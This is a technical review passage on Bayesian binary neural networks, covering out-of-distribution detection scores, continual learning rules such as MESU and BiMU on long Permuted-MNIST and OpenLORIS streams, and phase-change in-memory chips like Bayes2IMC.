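In *Logit Disagreement*, Raina (2025) found that predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction, detected unfamiliar inputs better than mutual information in most of his tests. Mutual information should do better if unfamiliar inputs have high epistemic uncertainty, because predictive entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty. Raina gave each weight an independent normal distribution, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10, and drew 500 posterior samples for every score.

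One reason Raina gives is that softmax probabilities are often overconfident. If two sampled networks favour class 1 over class 2 by 6 and 12 in their logits (the scores that enter the softmax), the softmax gives class 1 probabilities of 0.998 and 0.99999. The mutual information is then practically zero, although one lead is twice the other. He also observed that mutual information has a long tail, which hurts detection at strict thresholds.

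Aleatoric uncertainty, which mutual information leaves out, can also help with detection. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reports that total entropy separated unfamiliar from familiar text better than epistemic uncertainty alone, and attributes part of the improvement to aleatoric uncertainty.

Raina proposes measuring disagreement before the softmax. Each sampled network k supplies its logit z_k for the class with the highest averaged probability, and a tiny positive number replaces any logit that is not positive. The disagreement score is

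D = (Σ z_k)² / Σ z_k²

If all K logits are equal, D is K, and if one logit dominates, D is close to 1. For example, five logits of 10 give D = 5, while logits of 12, 9, 3, 1 and 0 give 25²/235, about 2.7. A low value suggests an OOD input. Two variants, the entropy of the normalised logits and the standard deviation of their logarithms, performed almost identically.

The table gives AUROCs. The percentages in brackets are the share of unfamiliar images missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

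| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clothing | 0.958 (29%) | 0.988 (6%) | 0.981 (9%) |
| MNIST, letters | 0.954 (25%) | 0.960 (22%) | 0.959 (22%) |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.948 (34%) | 0.967 (22%) | 0.968 (16%) |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.898 (54%) | 0.903 (51%) | 0.898 (44%) |

Logit disagreement clearly beat mutual information on most pairs and roughly matched predictive entropy. On CIFAR-10, Raina multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 at prediction time to increase the variation, so those scores do not come from the posterior as trained. A binary counterpart would be to shrink every λ in the last layer. For example, dividing λ = 3 by ten lowers the probability of +1 from 0.998 to 0.65.

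The formula for D would suit small devices, since it needs sums, squares and one division but no exponentials or logarithms. It is less clear whether D adds information in a binary network. If the last layer receives activations of −1 and +1, each squared activation is 1, so the variance of a logit due to that layer's weights is Σ(1 − tanh² λ_j) for every input. If only the last layer were random, then among inputs assigned to the same class, D would depend only on the average logit, apart from sampling noise and the truncation. Any further information would have to come from random weights in earlier layers.

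*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared two uncertainty scores, mutual information and the standard deviation of the predicted probability, and found that they gave nearly identical rankings of the test samples. If binary networks gave a similar result, using the standard deviation would reduce computation because it needs no logarithms.

### Small training sets and deterministic rivals

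Raina and Schmah limited their comparison of Bayesian and deterministic networks to small training sets because they expected prior information to help most when data are scarce. For each input, they averaged the logits of 500 sampled networks and used these "expected logits" in three ways.

The simplest score is the largest expected logit, which should be lower for unfamiliar inputs. A nearest-neighbour score measures how far an input's expected logits are from those of its k-th closest training image. The paper's class-conditional version also accounts for how much closer the input is to one class than to the others. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four OOD datasets.

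| Score | Network | MNIST, 500 images | MNIST, 5,000 images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Deterministic | 0.468 | 0.794 | 0.905 |
| Entropy | Bayesian | 0.858 | 0.956 | 0.912 |
| Largest logit | Deterministic | 0.414 | 0.761 | 0.907 |
| Largest logit | Bayesian | 0.892 | 0.964 | 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbour | Deterministic | 0.860 | 0.922 | 0.818 |
| Nearest neighbour | Bayesian | 0.846 | 0.925 | 0.813 |
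| Class-conditional neighbour | Deterministic | 0.849 | 0.940 | 0.903 |
| Class-conditional neighbour | Bayesian | 0.904 | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| Mutual information | Bayesian | 0.867 | 0.953 | 0.687 |

The large Bayesian advantage on MNIST depends heavily on which deterministic score is used for comparison. With 500 images, the deterministic network's entropy was worse than chance, but its nearest-neighbour score matched the Bayesian network's entropy. The deterministic network was also less accurate, at 84.2% against 92.6%. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights trained on a large photograph collection, the best Bayesian score beat the best deterministic one by 1.9 percentage points. The comparison did not include an ensemble.

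Mutual information did far worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, which was a single normal distribution per weight on CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two on MNIST. The shape of the prior cannot be the whole explanation, because mutual information never scored below 0.89 in the logit disagreement experiments, where Raina used a single normal distribution on both datasets. Those experiments also used more training data, a different CIFAR-10 network and the hundredfold increase in spread, any of which could have affected the scores.

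Expected logits are easy to compute in a binary network, since the device only has to average K score vectors. The nearest-neighbour scores also need memory to store logits for the training images. The small-data setting should suit a binary posterior. The weight that reached λ = 5 after 50,000 examples in the earlier calculation would reach only 0.05 after 500, leaving its sign almost completely uncertain.

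*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the corresponding argument about large datasets. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty falls, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. The uncertainty hole complicates the small-data case because large networks trained on few images can agree in their predictions even when their weights are poorly determined.

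### Correlated weights and the limits of any posterior

Most Bayesian binary networks treat their weights as independent. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Toure and Stephens (2026), tests the effect of this assumption at full precision. They write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, W = ABᵀ, and give every entry of A and B an independent normal distribution. Weights that share a row of A or B then vary together, and the model needs fewer parameters. They compare this low-rank posterior with a mean-field posterior and an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the OOD AUROCs for all three methods.

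| Training data | OOD data | Mean-field | Low-rank | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult intensive-care records | Newborn records | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
| Beijing air quality | Guangzhou air quality | 0.492 | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Film reviews | News articles | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.657 |

On air quality, the mean-field network did no better than chance, and the gap between it and the low-rank network was several times the variation between runs. The other gaps between the two networks were small relative to that variation. A deterministic network scored exactly 0.500 on all three tasks because the test used disagreement between samples, which is always zero for a single network. This makes the comparison unfair, and the deterministic network might have scored better if the test had used its confidence.

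The result suggests that treating weights as independent can do harm, but binary weights need a different remedy. Building a fixed matrix of λ values from two thin matrices would save memory, but the signs drawn from it would still be independent. To correlate the signs, a program would have to draw the thin matrices at random and then draw the signs from the resulting λ values. An ensemble is simpler, but its members do not always disagree enough. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks for graph data made very similar predictions, even at ordinary sizes.

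A better posterior may also help identify regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the label, mutual information is the expected regret under a Bayesian model's posterior. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared how well fourteen methods identified regret on datasets in which several people had labelled each image. The best methods were largely different from those that best detected OOD inputs.

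Paplhám and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the ideal score for each task. For OOD detection, this is p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the probability density of an input under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its density under the familiar one. This ratio does not involve the labels, and a network trained only to predict labels estimates neither density, whatever the precision of its weights.

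## Experiments on long data streams

A device that learns from a stream receives images one at a time, updates its weights and discards each image, and what it has to recognise may change along the way. A Bayesian network can learn this way by using the posterior after one batch as the prior for the next, but repeating this step over a long stream makes a binary network almost certain of every weight. Cottart and colleagues designed their training rule, BiMU (Binary Metaplasticity from Uncertainty), to prevent this, and they report AUROC figures for Bayesian binary networks trained on streams.

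### Posterior saturation

With a mean-field Bernoulli posterior, learning from a stream amounts to addition. Meng and colleagues' rule settles at the prior value of λ plus the evidence from the data. If the previous posterior is the prior, each batch gives

λ_t = λ_{t−1} − ∂L/∂μ

where L is the expected loss on the new batch and μ = tanh λ is the mean of the weight. Batches that keep favouring the same sign move λ steadily away from zero.

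Inconsistent evidence also makes |λ| grow, but more slowly. Suppose each task in a stream randomly adds 5 or −5 to a weight's λ. After 1,000 tasks, the typical size of λ is about 5 · √1000 ≈ 158, and the less likely sign has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁷. Networks drawn from such a posterior are identical, so the mutual information score is zero for every input. Learning has also practically stopped, because about 32 tasks in a row would have to favour the other sign before the weight was likely to flip.

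This certainty would be justified if a single setting of the weights had to explain the whole stream. Bayes' rule in this form assumes so, but the assumption fails when the tasks change. Repetition has a similar effect. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* that a model that revisits the same dataset grows more and more overconfident, because each pass counts as new evidence.

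### Hidden weights as memory

Binary networks without a posterior can freeze too. Under the straight-through estimator, a hidden number can keep growing long after its weight has reached the best sign. In *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks*, Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021) used the size of the hidden number as an indicator of the weight's importance. They proved for a simplified task that flipping a weight does more damage when its hidden number is larger, and they observed the same pattern in a network trained on MNIST.

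Their method, Synaptic Metaplasticity, protects important weights. It multiplies any update that would move a hidden number W towards zero by

1 − tanh²(m · W)

and leaves updates in the other direction unchanged. With m = 1.35, the value used in the main experiments, the factor is 0.98 at W = 0.1, 0.24 at W = 1 and 0.001 at W = 3. It has the same form as the variance of a binary weight with λ = m · W.

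Laborieux and colleagues tested the method on Permuted-MNIST, in which each task scrambles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way. After six tasks, an ordinary binary network classified the first task with 9.2% accuracy, about as well as guessing, while a network with metaplasticity reached 96.9%. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 96.8%, but it requires a signal when one task ends and the next begins. A later review, *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), also describes the two methods as performing similarly.

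However, the protection is almost permanent. When Laborieux and colleagues trained a network on ten tasks, it kept its accuracy on the first ones but learned the last one less well. They expect a network to learn nothing new once all its weights are protected. They also tried a more complex rule, which gives each weight several hidden variables that change at different speeds. With this rule, the network gradually forgot the oldest tasks in favour of new ones.

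### Gradual forgetting in MESU

*Bayesian Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced MESU (Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty), a rule for normally distributed weights with gradual forgetting built in. Bonnet and colleagues derive it from a posterior that covers only the most recent N batches. Each update multiplies the posterior by the likelihood of the new batch and divides it by the likelihood of the batch that drops out of the window.

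The device no longer has the old batch, so it has to estimate that batch's likelihood. Bonnet and colleagues assume that all batches contributed equally and remove 1/N of the accumulated evidence at each update. They acknowledge that this may not hold for real tasks. The assumption also means that batches lose influence gradually instead of dropping out of the window all at once. A batch keeps (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, of its original influence after N updates, and about 5% after 3N.

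In MESU, the variance of a weight sets the step size for its mean, so uncertain weights change quickly and certain ones slowly. Without forgetting, the variance shrinks towards zero as updates accumulate. With forgetting, it levels off at

1/(N · H + 1/σ²)

where H is the curvature of the loss and σ² is the prior variance. For H = 0.01, N = 10,000 and σ² = 1, the variance settles at about 0.01. Without forgetting, it would be about 0.0001 after a million updates and would still be falling.

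Bonnet and colleagues tested this by training networks on MNIST for 1,000 passes. A similar Bayesian method without forgetting could no longer separate digits from unfamiliar images as its weight variances collapsed, while MESU's AUROC stayed close to 1.0. (The unfamiliar images were scrambled digits according to the paper's text, but pictures of clothing according to a figure caption.) On a stream of 200 Permuted-MNIST tasks, the method without forgetting eventually reached only about 70% accuracy on each new task and had the worst OOD detection of the methods compared. Real-valued Bayesian networks can therefore also saturate.

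MESU can widen a weight's distribution without changing its mean. A binary weight's variance is determined by its mean, so raising the variance from 0.01 to 0.42 requires lowering the mean from 0.995 to 0.76. Any rule that restores uncertainty about a binary weight must therefore bring the probabilities of its two signs closer together, which erases part of what the weight has stored.

### The BiMU update

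Cottart and colleagues apply the fading memory to Bernoulli posteriors. For each batch, BiMU looks for the distribution q that minimises

L + (1 − 1/N) · KL(q ‖ q_{t−1}) + (1/N) · KL(q ‖ p)

The expected loss L favours distributions that fit the new batch. The middle term keeps q close to the previous posterior q_{t−1}, and the last term pulls it towards the original prior p. Setting the derivative with respect to one weight's λ to zero gives

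λ_t = λ_{t−1} − ∂L/∂μ − (λ_{t−1} − λ_prior)/N

This is Bayes' rule on a stream with one addition: each update also removes 1/N of the distance to the prior.

Cottart and colleagues do not use the update in this form. They work with the gradient with respect to λ instead of μ, expand the equation around the previous value, and obtain

λ_t = λ_{t−1} − η · [∂L/∂λ + (λ_{t−1} − λ_prior)/(N cosh² λ_{t−1})]

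1/η = 1/cosh² λ + 2 tanh(λ) · ∂L/∂λ + ∂²L/∂λ²

with the second line evaluated at λ_{t−1}. The second derivative is difficult to estimate in a network, so they replace it with 1/α_max + 2|∂L/∂λ|. The step size η is then always positive and never exceeds the chosen maximum α_max.

The replacement makes the step size asymmetric. With λ = 2 and α_max = 1, η is 0.88 when the gradient is −1, which strengthens the positive sign, and 0.20 when the gradient is +1, which weakens it. Like Synaptic Metaplasticity, BiMU therefore strengthens a sign faster than it weakens it.

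Cottart and colleagues write that this asymmetry "emerges directly from the Bayesian formulation and the bounded learning-rate construction". Only the learning-rate construction can be responsible. The expected loss is linear in the mean of any single weight, so the exact second derivative is −2 tanh(λ) · ∂L/∂λ. This cancels the asymmetric term in 1/η and leaves η = cosh² λ, which reduces the update to the simpler one above. The asymmetry is therefore a design choice that only experiments can justify.

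### Whether the pull to the prior prevents saturation

The pull to the prior contains the factor 1/cosh² λ, which is 0.01 at λ = 3 and 0.0002 at λ = 5. It therefore seems to fade just where saturation is worst. But the exact data gradient fades by the same factor, since

∂L/∂λ = (1 − tanh² λ) · ∂L/∂μ

and 1 − tanh² λ equals 1/cosh² λ. The pull and a steady data gradient therefore cancel at

λ = λ_prior − N · ∂L/∂μ

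whatever the step size. With a prior of zero, N = 700 and a steady gradient of −0.002, the balance lies at λ = 1.4, where the probability of +1 is 0.94. With a gradient of −0.01, it lies at λ = 7, and the weight is practically fixed. A finite N thus limits |λ|, but not necessarily to a useful range.

The experiments used an update that scales the data term and the pull by separate multipliers. For the 1,000-task experiment described below, these multipliers move the balance to about λ_prior − 147,000 · ∂L/∂μ, so a steady gradient of −0.002 would lead to λ ≈ 294. The pull could keep weights uncertain only if their gradients averaged to nearly zero over time, as they may well do across unrelated tasks.

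The cap on the step size probably does more to preserve uncertainty. An exact step size of cosh² λ would compensate for the fading gradient, but with the cap, a weight changes more slowly as it becomes more certain. Under the experiment's settings and the same steady gradient, a weight that starts at zero would reach λ ≈ 3.7 after one task of 60,000 images and 4.9 after ten. Without the slowdown, it would pass 200 during the first task. The drawback is that the weight is just as slow to become uncertain again, because opposing gradients fade too.

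The asymmetry tends to reduce uncertainty. In the example with λ = 2, gradients of −1 and +1 sum to zero, but the two steps together move λ away from zero by 0.6 to 0.7. The effect is much weaker for small gradients. Under the experiment's settings, an opposing step at large |λ| is half the size of a reinforcing one when the gradient with respect to λ is about 0.7, but only 1.5% smaller when the gradient is 0.01.

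These calculations use exact gradients, but in the experiments Cottart and colleagues estimated the gradient from 5 or 10 draws of relaxed weights, so the actual balance points are noisy and only approximately correct.

### One thousand Permuted-MNIST tasks

Cottart and colleagues trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 100 units, on 1,000 Permuted-MNIST tasks in succession. Each network saw every image once, with a batch size of one, and could not store images. The table gives averages over five runs. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's accuracy from just after the network learns it to the end of the stream. The unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

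| Method | Accuracy after a single task | Accuracy on the last five of 1,000 tasks | AUROC | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMU | 94.67% | 90.30% | 0.99 | −0.82 |
| BayesBiNN | 93.22% | 41.12% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Synaptic Metaplasticity | 71.40% | 10.27% | | −0.001 |
| Straight-through estimator | 77.56% | 29.35% | 0.69 | −0.57 |
| MESU (real-valued) | 96.10% | 91.69% | 0.95 | |
| Online EWC (real-valued) | 96.06% | 81.78% | 0.66 | |
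| Gradient descent (real-valued) | 96.03% | 66.64% | 0.87 | |

BayesBiNN learned a single task nearly as well as BiMU, so its low accuracy at the end must come from the length of the stream. In a shorter experiment with 100 tasks, its accuracy on the last five was 68%. BiMU scored 90.3% after both 100 and 1,000 tasks, so it seems to have reached a steady state. BayesBiNN had the advantage of being told where each task began.

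By the end of the stream, BiMU had forgotten most of what it learned. If it reached about 92% accuracy on a typical task, a backward transfer of −0.82 means its accuracy on that task fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Cottart and colleagues argue that backward transfer is misleading on such long streams, since Synaptic Metaplasticity gets a nearly perfect value only because it had little accuracy to lose. They are right that a value near zero does not prove retention, but a value of −0.82 does show forgetting. The experiment measures a network's ability to keep learning rather than to accumulate knowledge.

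The conditions also put Synaptic Metaplasticity at a disadvantage. It was developed with two layers of 4,096 units and 40 passes per task, and its accuracy in the small network was already low after one task. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with the resources it was designed for.

On OOD detection, BiMU's AUROC of 0.99 is far above BayesBiNN's 0.57, which has a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. Its lead over MESU, whose standard deviation is 0.03, is small by comparison. Cottart and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the uncertainty score used to compute each AUROC, but the appendix does not name it, so the figures do not show how much of BiMU's success comes from disagreement among its sampled networks.

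Pictures of clothing are an easy out-of-distribution test for a digit classifier because they tend to have many more bright pixels than digits. Adding up the pixel values would separate many of the images, even after scrambling, which does not change an image's total brightness. When Cottart and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 hidden units, BiMU's AUROC was 1.00, but plain gradient descent with real-valued weights reached 0.98 without a posterior. BayesBiNN's AUROC rose to 0.80 and its accuracy to 86.61%, compared with an accuracy of 95.20% for BiMU. A larger network therefore delays the loss of plasticity considerably.

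BiMU needs 0.32 megabytes of memory to train the small network, the same as plain gradient descent, because it stores one 32-bit λ per weight. MESU and BayesBiNN each need 0.64 megabytes, because MESU stores two numbers per weight and BayesBiNN keeps a copy of the previous posterior.

### Memory length and activation function

Cottart and colleagues also varied N in the 100-task experiment.

| N | Accuracy on the last five tasks | AUROC |
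|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.09% | 0.99 |
| 400 | 73.46% | 1.00 |
| 700 | 90.29% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 89.07% | 0.98 |
| 1,900 | 86.55% | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 83.70% | 0.94 |
| BayesBiNN | 67.91% | 0.75 |

The value of N is not a number of images. With the settings for the 1,000-task experiment, a weight near λ = 0 that receives no gradient takes about 82,000 images, or 1.4 tasks, to lose 63% of its λ. A weight at λ = 3 would take about 100 times as long to lose the same share if it kept decaying at its initial rate. If the other settings stayed the same, a weight near λ = 0 would take only about 12,000 images, a fifth of a task, with N = 100, which would explain the poor accuracy. With N = 100,000, it would take 12 million images, twice the length of the whole 100-task stream, so there would be practically no forgetting.

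BiMU still beat BayesBiNN by 16 percentage points with N = 100,000. Cottart and colleagues attribute this advantage to the step size, which is consistent with the calculation that the cap slows the growth of |λ|. In histograms, the trained probabilities peak sharply near 0 and 1 for BayesBiNN and for BiMU with very large N, and less sharply for BiMU with N around 700.

At N = 100, the network had an AUROC of 0.99 but misclassified nearly three quarters of the digits, so a network can separate digits from clothing well without being a useful classifier. A designer who looked only at the AUROC in this table would choose a setting that makes the device almost useless for its main task.

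The choice of activation function mattered about as much as forgetting. BiMU and BayesBiNN both used the alternative to the sign function described earlier, which Cottart and colleagues call the "reverse binary gate". The gate improved OOD detection and raised BiMU's accuracy after 100 tasks from 81.78% to 90.29%. But it lowered MESU's AUROC to 0.80, from 0.91 with ReLU activations.

In the 1,000-task comparison, BiMU used the activation function that suited it best, as did MESU, but the straight-through network used the sign function. BiMU and BayesBiNN used K = 5 samples, MESU used K = 10, and the other methods used a single network. The fairest comparison in the table is between BiMU and BayesBiNN, because both used the same activation function and the same K.

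The tuning may still have favoured one of the methods. Cottart and colleagues ran 200 trials per method on a stream of only ten tasks, and chose settings by accuracy rather than OOD detection. These settings may work poorly on a thousand tasks, especially for a method such as BayesBiNN that has no built-in forgetting.

### OpenLORIS-Object

OpenLORIS-Object is a more realistic benchmark, with images of everyday objects recorded for robotics research. Its 12 tasks show the same objects under changes in lighting, occlusion, pixel corruption and clutter, each at three levels of difficulty. Cottart and colleagues extracted 25,088 features from each image with VGG19, a network pretrained on a large photograph collection, and kept its weights fixed. Only a linear classifier on these features learned from the stream. They also tested random subsets of 1,024 and 8,192 features to simulate a device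 with less memory.

The OOD inputs were images of the class "toy", which was removed from the training data. The Bayesian methods drew ten samples. For a method that trains one network, the aleatoric score is the entropy of that network's output.

| Method | Score | AUROC, 1,024 features | AUROC, 8,192 features | AUROC, 25,088 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMU | Epistemic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
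| BiMU | Aleatoric | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BayesBiNN | Epistemic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| BayesBiNN | Aleatoric | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Straight-through estimator | Aleatoric | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| MESU | Epistemic | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| MESU | Aleatoric | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Online EWC | Aleatoric | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gradient descent | Aleatoric | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

BayesBiNN matched BiMU's epistemic AUROC at every size. Its accuracy was also close, at 89.37% against BiMU's 90.62% with all the features. The whole dataset has about as many images as seven Permuted-MNIST tasks, so the posterior had much less time to saturate. On a stream of this length, BiMU's forgetting did not measurably improve OOD detection.

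With all 25,088 features, the aleatoric score detected out-of-distribution data better than the epistemic score, which measures disagreement among samples, for both Bayesian binary methods but not for MESU. With 1,024 features, using the epistemic score raised BiMU's AUROC from 0.96 to 1.00. Online EWC reached 0.97 and 1.00 on the two smaller feature sets with a single real-valued network, so good detection in those cases required neither sampling nor a posterior over the weights.

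Among networks with binary weights, the Bayesian methods did much better. With all the features, BiMU's aleatoric score had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for the straight-through network. The aleatoric score ignores disagreement between the networks, so most of the improvement must come from how BiMU trains its weights or from averaging over ten networks. An ensemble of straight-through networks might achieve some of the same improvement.

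Some of the baselines may be unusually weak. Plain gradient descent had an AUROC of 0.50 in every run with 1,024 features, but 1.00 with 8,192. Tuning had selected a learning rate of 89.5 for the smaller size and 0.01 for the larger. Such a high learning rate can produce scores so large that the softmax gives nearly every image a confidence of 1, so the detector cannot rank the images. A baseline tuned for detection would probably have done better.

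The accuracy ranking depended on preprocessing. On the raw features, BiMU reached 89.19%, ahead of MESU and online EWC. When Cottart and colleagues rescaled each of 8,192 features to a standard mean and variance, MESU reached 92.55% and online EWC 92.34%, compared with 90.98% for BiMU. They argue that these statistics are not available in advance to a device on an open-ended stream. That is reasonable, although a device could estimate them from a short calibration run if some drift were tolerable. With the rescaled features, every AUROC they report is at least 0.99, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes the methods.

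One held-out class is also a narrow test. VGG19 had learned its features from a far larger and more varied set of photographs, so the features were informative even for objects missing from the classifier's training data. It is unclear whether the results would hold for a small binary network that has to learn its own features from the stream.

### Familiar inputs for a network that forgets

OOD inputs are usually defined relative to all the training data, but this definition is ambiguous for a network that forgets. By the end of the 1,000-task stream, BiMU classified most earlier tasks no better than chance. It had trained on 60,000 digits scrambled as in the first task, but its predictions for such digits were no longer reliable. Flagging one of them as OOD would count as a false alarm under the usual definition, even though the warning would be useful.

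Bonnet and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by counting only the most recent permutation as familiar. They say that MESU forgets old tasks by design, and suggest that storing a few old examples could help in applications that need occasional recall. Neither Bonnet's group nor Cottart's reports how much its networks' predictions disagree on forgotten tasks.

One could test this by comparing the network's uncertainty on digits from an early permutation and from one it has never seen. If forgetting is complete, both should receive similarly high uncertainty scores. But weights that once reached a large |λ| return to the prior very slowly, so some may keep their old signs after the rest of the solution has been overwritten. The network could then give confident wrong answers on old tasks. The unseen permutation would also be a harder test than clothing images, because its images have the same brightness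 as the familiar ones.

Continued training also changes which inputs are familiar to the network. If a camera lens slowly clouds over and the device keeps learning from its images, the cloudy images become normal and the alarm stops. Rare conditions can become unfamiliar again, so a device that learned to recognise objects in snow may raise alarms the following winter. Cottart and colleagues also note that if the inputs look the same but their correct labels change, the sampled networks may continue to agree, because disagreement is computed without the labels.

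N therefore affects both what a device remembers and what it reports as unfamiliar. BiMU has only one N for both purposes, although they can require different values. For example, a monitoring system may need to remember a dangerous condition for years, while its classifier has to adapt within hours.

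## Device simulations and laboratory chips

The experiments so far ran in software, where generating random numbers and reading memory were minor concerns. On a battery-powered device, both use up a limited supply of energy. Each of the K posterior samples behind a prediction needs its own random signs and its own pass through the network. With 14 million binary weights and K = 10, the device needs 140 million random signs per image, even if it draws each weight only once per pass.

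Yang, Malhotra and colleagues (2019), in *All-Spin Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculated that a magnetic device can generate one random bit with about 57 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a billionth of a microjoule). At that rate, 140 million bits take 8 microjoules, but sampling a sign takes more than one fair bit on average if its probability isn't one half. Each pass also uses energy to read the whole posterior from memory again. Yang and colleagues attributed almost half of the energy that a conventional chip uses on a large network to memory access and leakage.

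### Computing inside the memory

In-memory computing saves energy by multiplying where the chip stores the weights. The memory is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing. The device's conductance represents a weight, and the voltage on its row represents an input. The current through the device is the product of the two (Ohm's law), and the currents of all devices in a column add up on their shared wire (Kirchhoff's current law). If 0.2 volts reach a device of 10 microsiemens and 0.1 volts reach one of 30 microsiemens, the column carries 2 + 3 = 5 microamperes, which is the weighted sum of the inputs. Conductance cannot be negative, so many designs represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

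The sum is an analogue current, but the rest of the chip is usually digital, so most designs need analogue-to-digital converters. Katti and colleagues cite estimates that these converters use up to 87% of a core's power and 60% of its area.

A crossbar works best when the weights stay the same, but in a Bayesian network they change with every posterior sample. Rewriting all the devices for each sample would take too much time and energy. A chip can instead store the probability of each weight's sign and draw the sign as it reads the memory, as Bayes2IMC does. A chip can also keep the signs fixed and randomise the signals around them, or store many sampled networks side by side.

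The randomness can come from the devices themselves. In a magnetic tunnel junction, a thin insulator separates two magnets, and the resistance is low when they point the same way and high when they point in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues use a current to push one magnet into an unstable middle position, from which heat makes it fall either way with equal probability. Each repetition gives a new random bit. In other memory devices, each write leaves the conductance off target by a random amount, so the device supplies one random number and largely keeps it until the next write.

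### Drawing signs in phase-change memory

Bayes2IMC, by Katti and colleagues, uses phase-change memory, whose conductance depends on how much of the material is crystalline. Each crossbar has a weight plane of 128 rows, which stores one parameter per binary weight, and a noise plane of 16 rows, which supplies the randomness.

The noise is approximately normal, so the chip stores z = Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of +1 and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A standard normal number falls below z with probability p. The following example shows how a sign is drawn for a weight with λ = 1.

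- The probability of +1 is 0.88, so z is 1.18. The chip multiplies this by 8 and stores it as a conductance difference of 9.4 microsiemens.
- A cell in the noise plane holds two devices with the same target conductance. Their difference is random, with a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of one microsiemens.
- The chip reads the weight cell for one pulse and the noise cell for eight, and adds the two charges. If the noise is −0.5, the total is 9.4 − 4 = 5.4 and the weight is +1. If the noise is −1.5, the total is 9.4 − 12 = −2.6 and the weight is −1.

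The circuit needs only the sign of the total, so a simple comparison replaces the analogue-to-digital converter. Meanwhile, the 8-bit input for the current row goes to a digital accumulator under each column, which adds or subtracts it according to the sign. The chip then moves to the next row. After 128 rows, each accumulator holds a complete weighted sum for one posterior sample. This is slower than an ordinary crossbar, which sums all its rows at once.

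The values in the noise plane are nearly fixed once the chip has written the devices, because writing them produces most of the noise and reading them adds much less. For each row of weights, a simple pseudorandom generator selects one of the 16 noise rows, so all 128 weights in a column share the same 16 noise values. A weight with p = 0.5 should be positive half of the time, but the actual fraction depends on its column's 16 values and is typically between 0.38 and 0.63. Katti and colleagues report that reusing the noise rows does not affect accuracy.

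The chip's limited conductance range causes a second distortion. The chip clips λ to between −3.3 and +3.3, so the less likely sign of any weight keeps a probability of at least 0.14%. Training can push λ far beyond this range. If it did so for all 14 million weights, networks sampled in software would be practically identical, but each network sampled on an otherwise ideal chip would have about 19,000 weights with the less likely sign. Part of the disagreement between samples may therefore come from the hardware's range rather than the data.

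In a convolutional layer, a posterior sample applies the same filter at every position in an image, but Bayes2IMC draws signs during each multiplication and so probably uses different signs at each position. Some of the random variation would then average out across the image, which would tend to reduce disagreement among predictions.

### Accuracy and detection in the Bayes2IMC simulation

Katti and colleagues simulated the chip rather than building it. They trained a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with BayesBiNN, adding noise during training to prepare it for the hardware, and ran it in a simulator based on measurements of over 10,000 phase-change devices. They drew ten samples per prediction and repeated the simulated programming and testing six times.

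| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, software, 32-bit parameters | 93.68% |
| Bayesian, software, 5-bit parameters | 93.63% |
| Bayesian, simulated chip | 91.22% |
| Bayesian, simulated chip with output correction | 92.26% |
| Single network, straight-through estimator, software | 93.36% |

Storing λ in five bits made almost no difference, so nearly all of the loss must come from device errors. When the chip writes a parameter slightly wrong, all ten samples have the same error, so averaging them does not remove it. Accuracy varied by about 1.5 percentage points from one simulated chip to another.

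To correct the outputs, Katti and colleagues ran 2,000 validation images through each programmed chip and compared its logits with those from software. For each class, they fitted one normal distribution to the logits of images in the class and another to the logits of all other images. Suppose the logits of cat photographs have mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5 in software, but mean 4 and standard deviation 2 on the chip. If the image shows a cat, a chip logit of 5 is half a standard deviation above the mean, so it is corrected to 6.75. They repeat the calculation assuming the image does not show a cat, then average the two results, weighted by the probability of each case. This reduced the variation between chips to 0.4 points.

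The single binary network lost no accuracy on the simulated chip because it needs only two conductance levels. It was therefore about one percentage point more accurate there than the corrected Bayesian network, and it needed one pass instead of ten.

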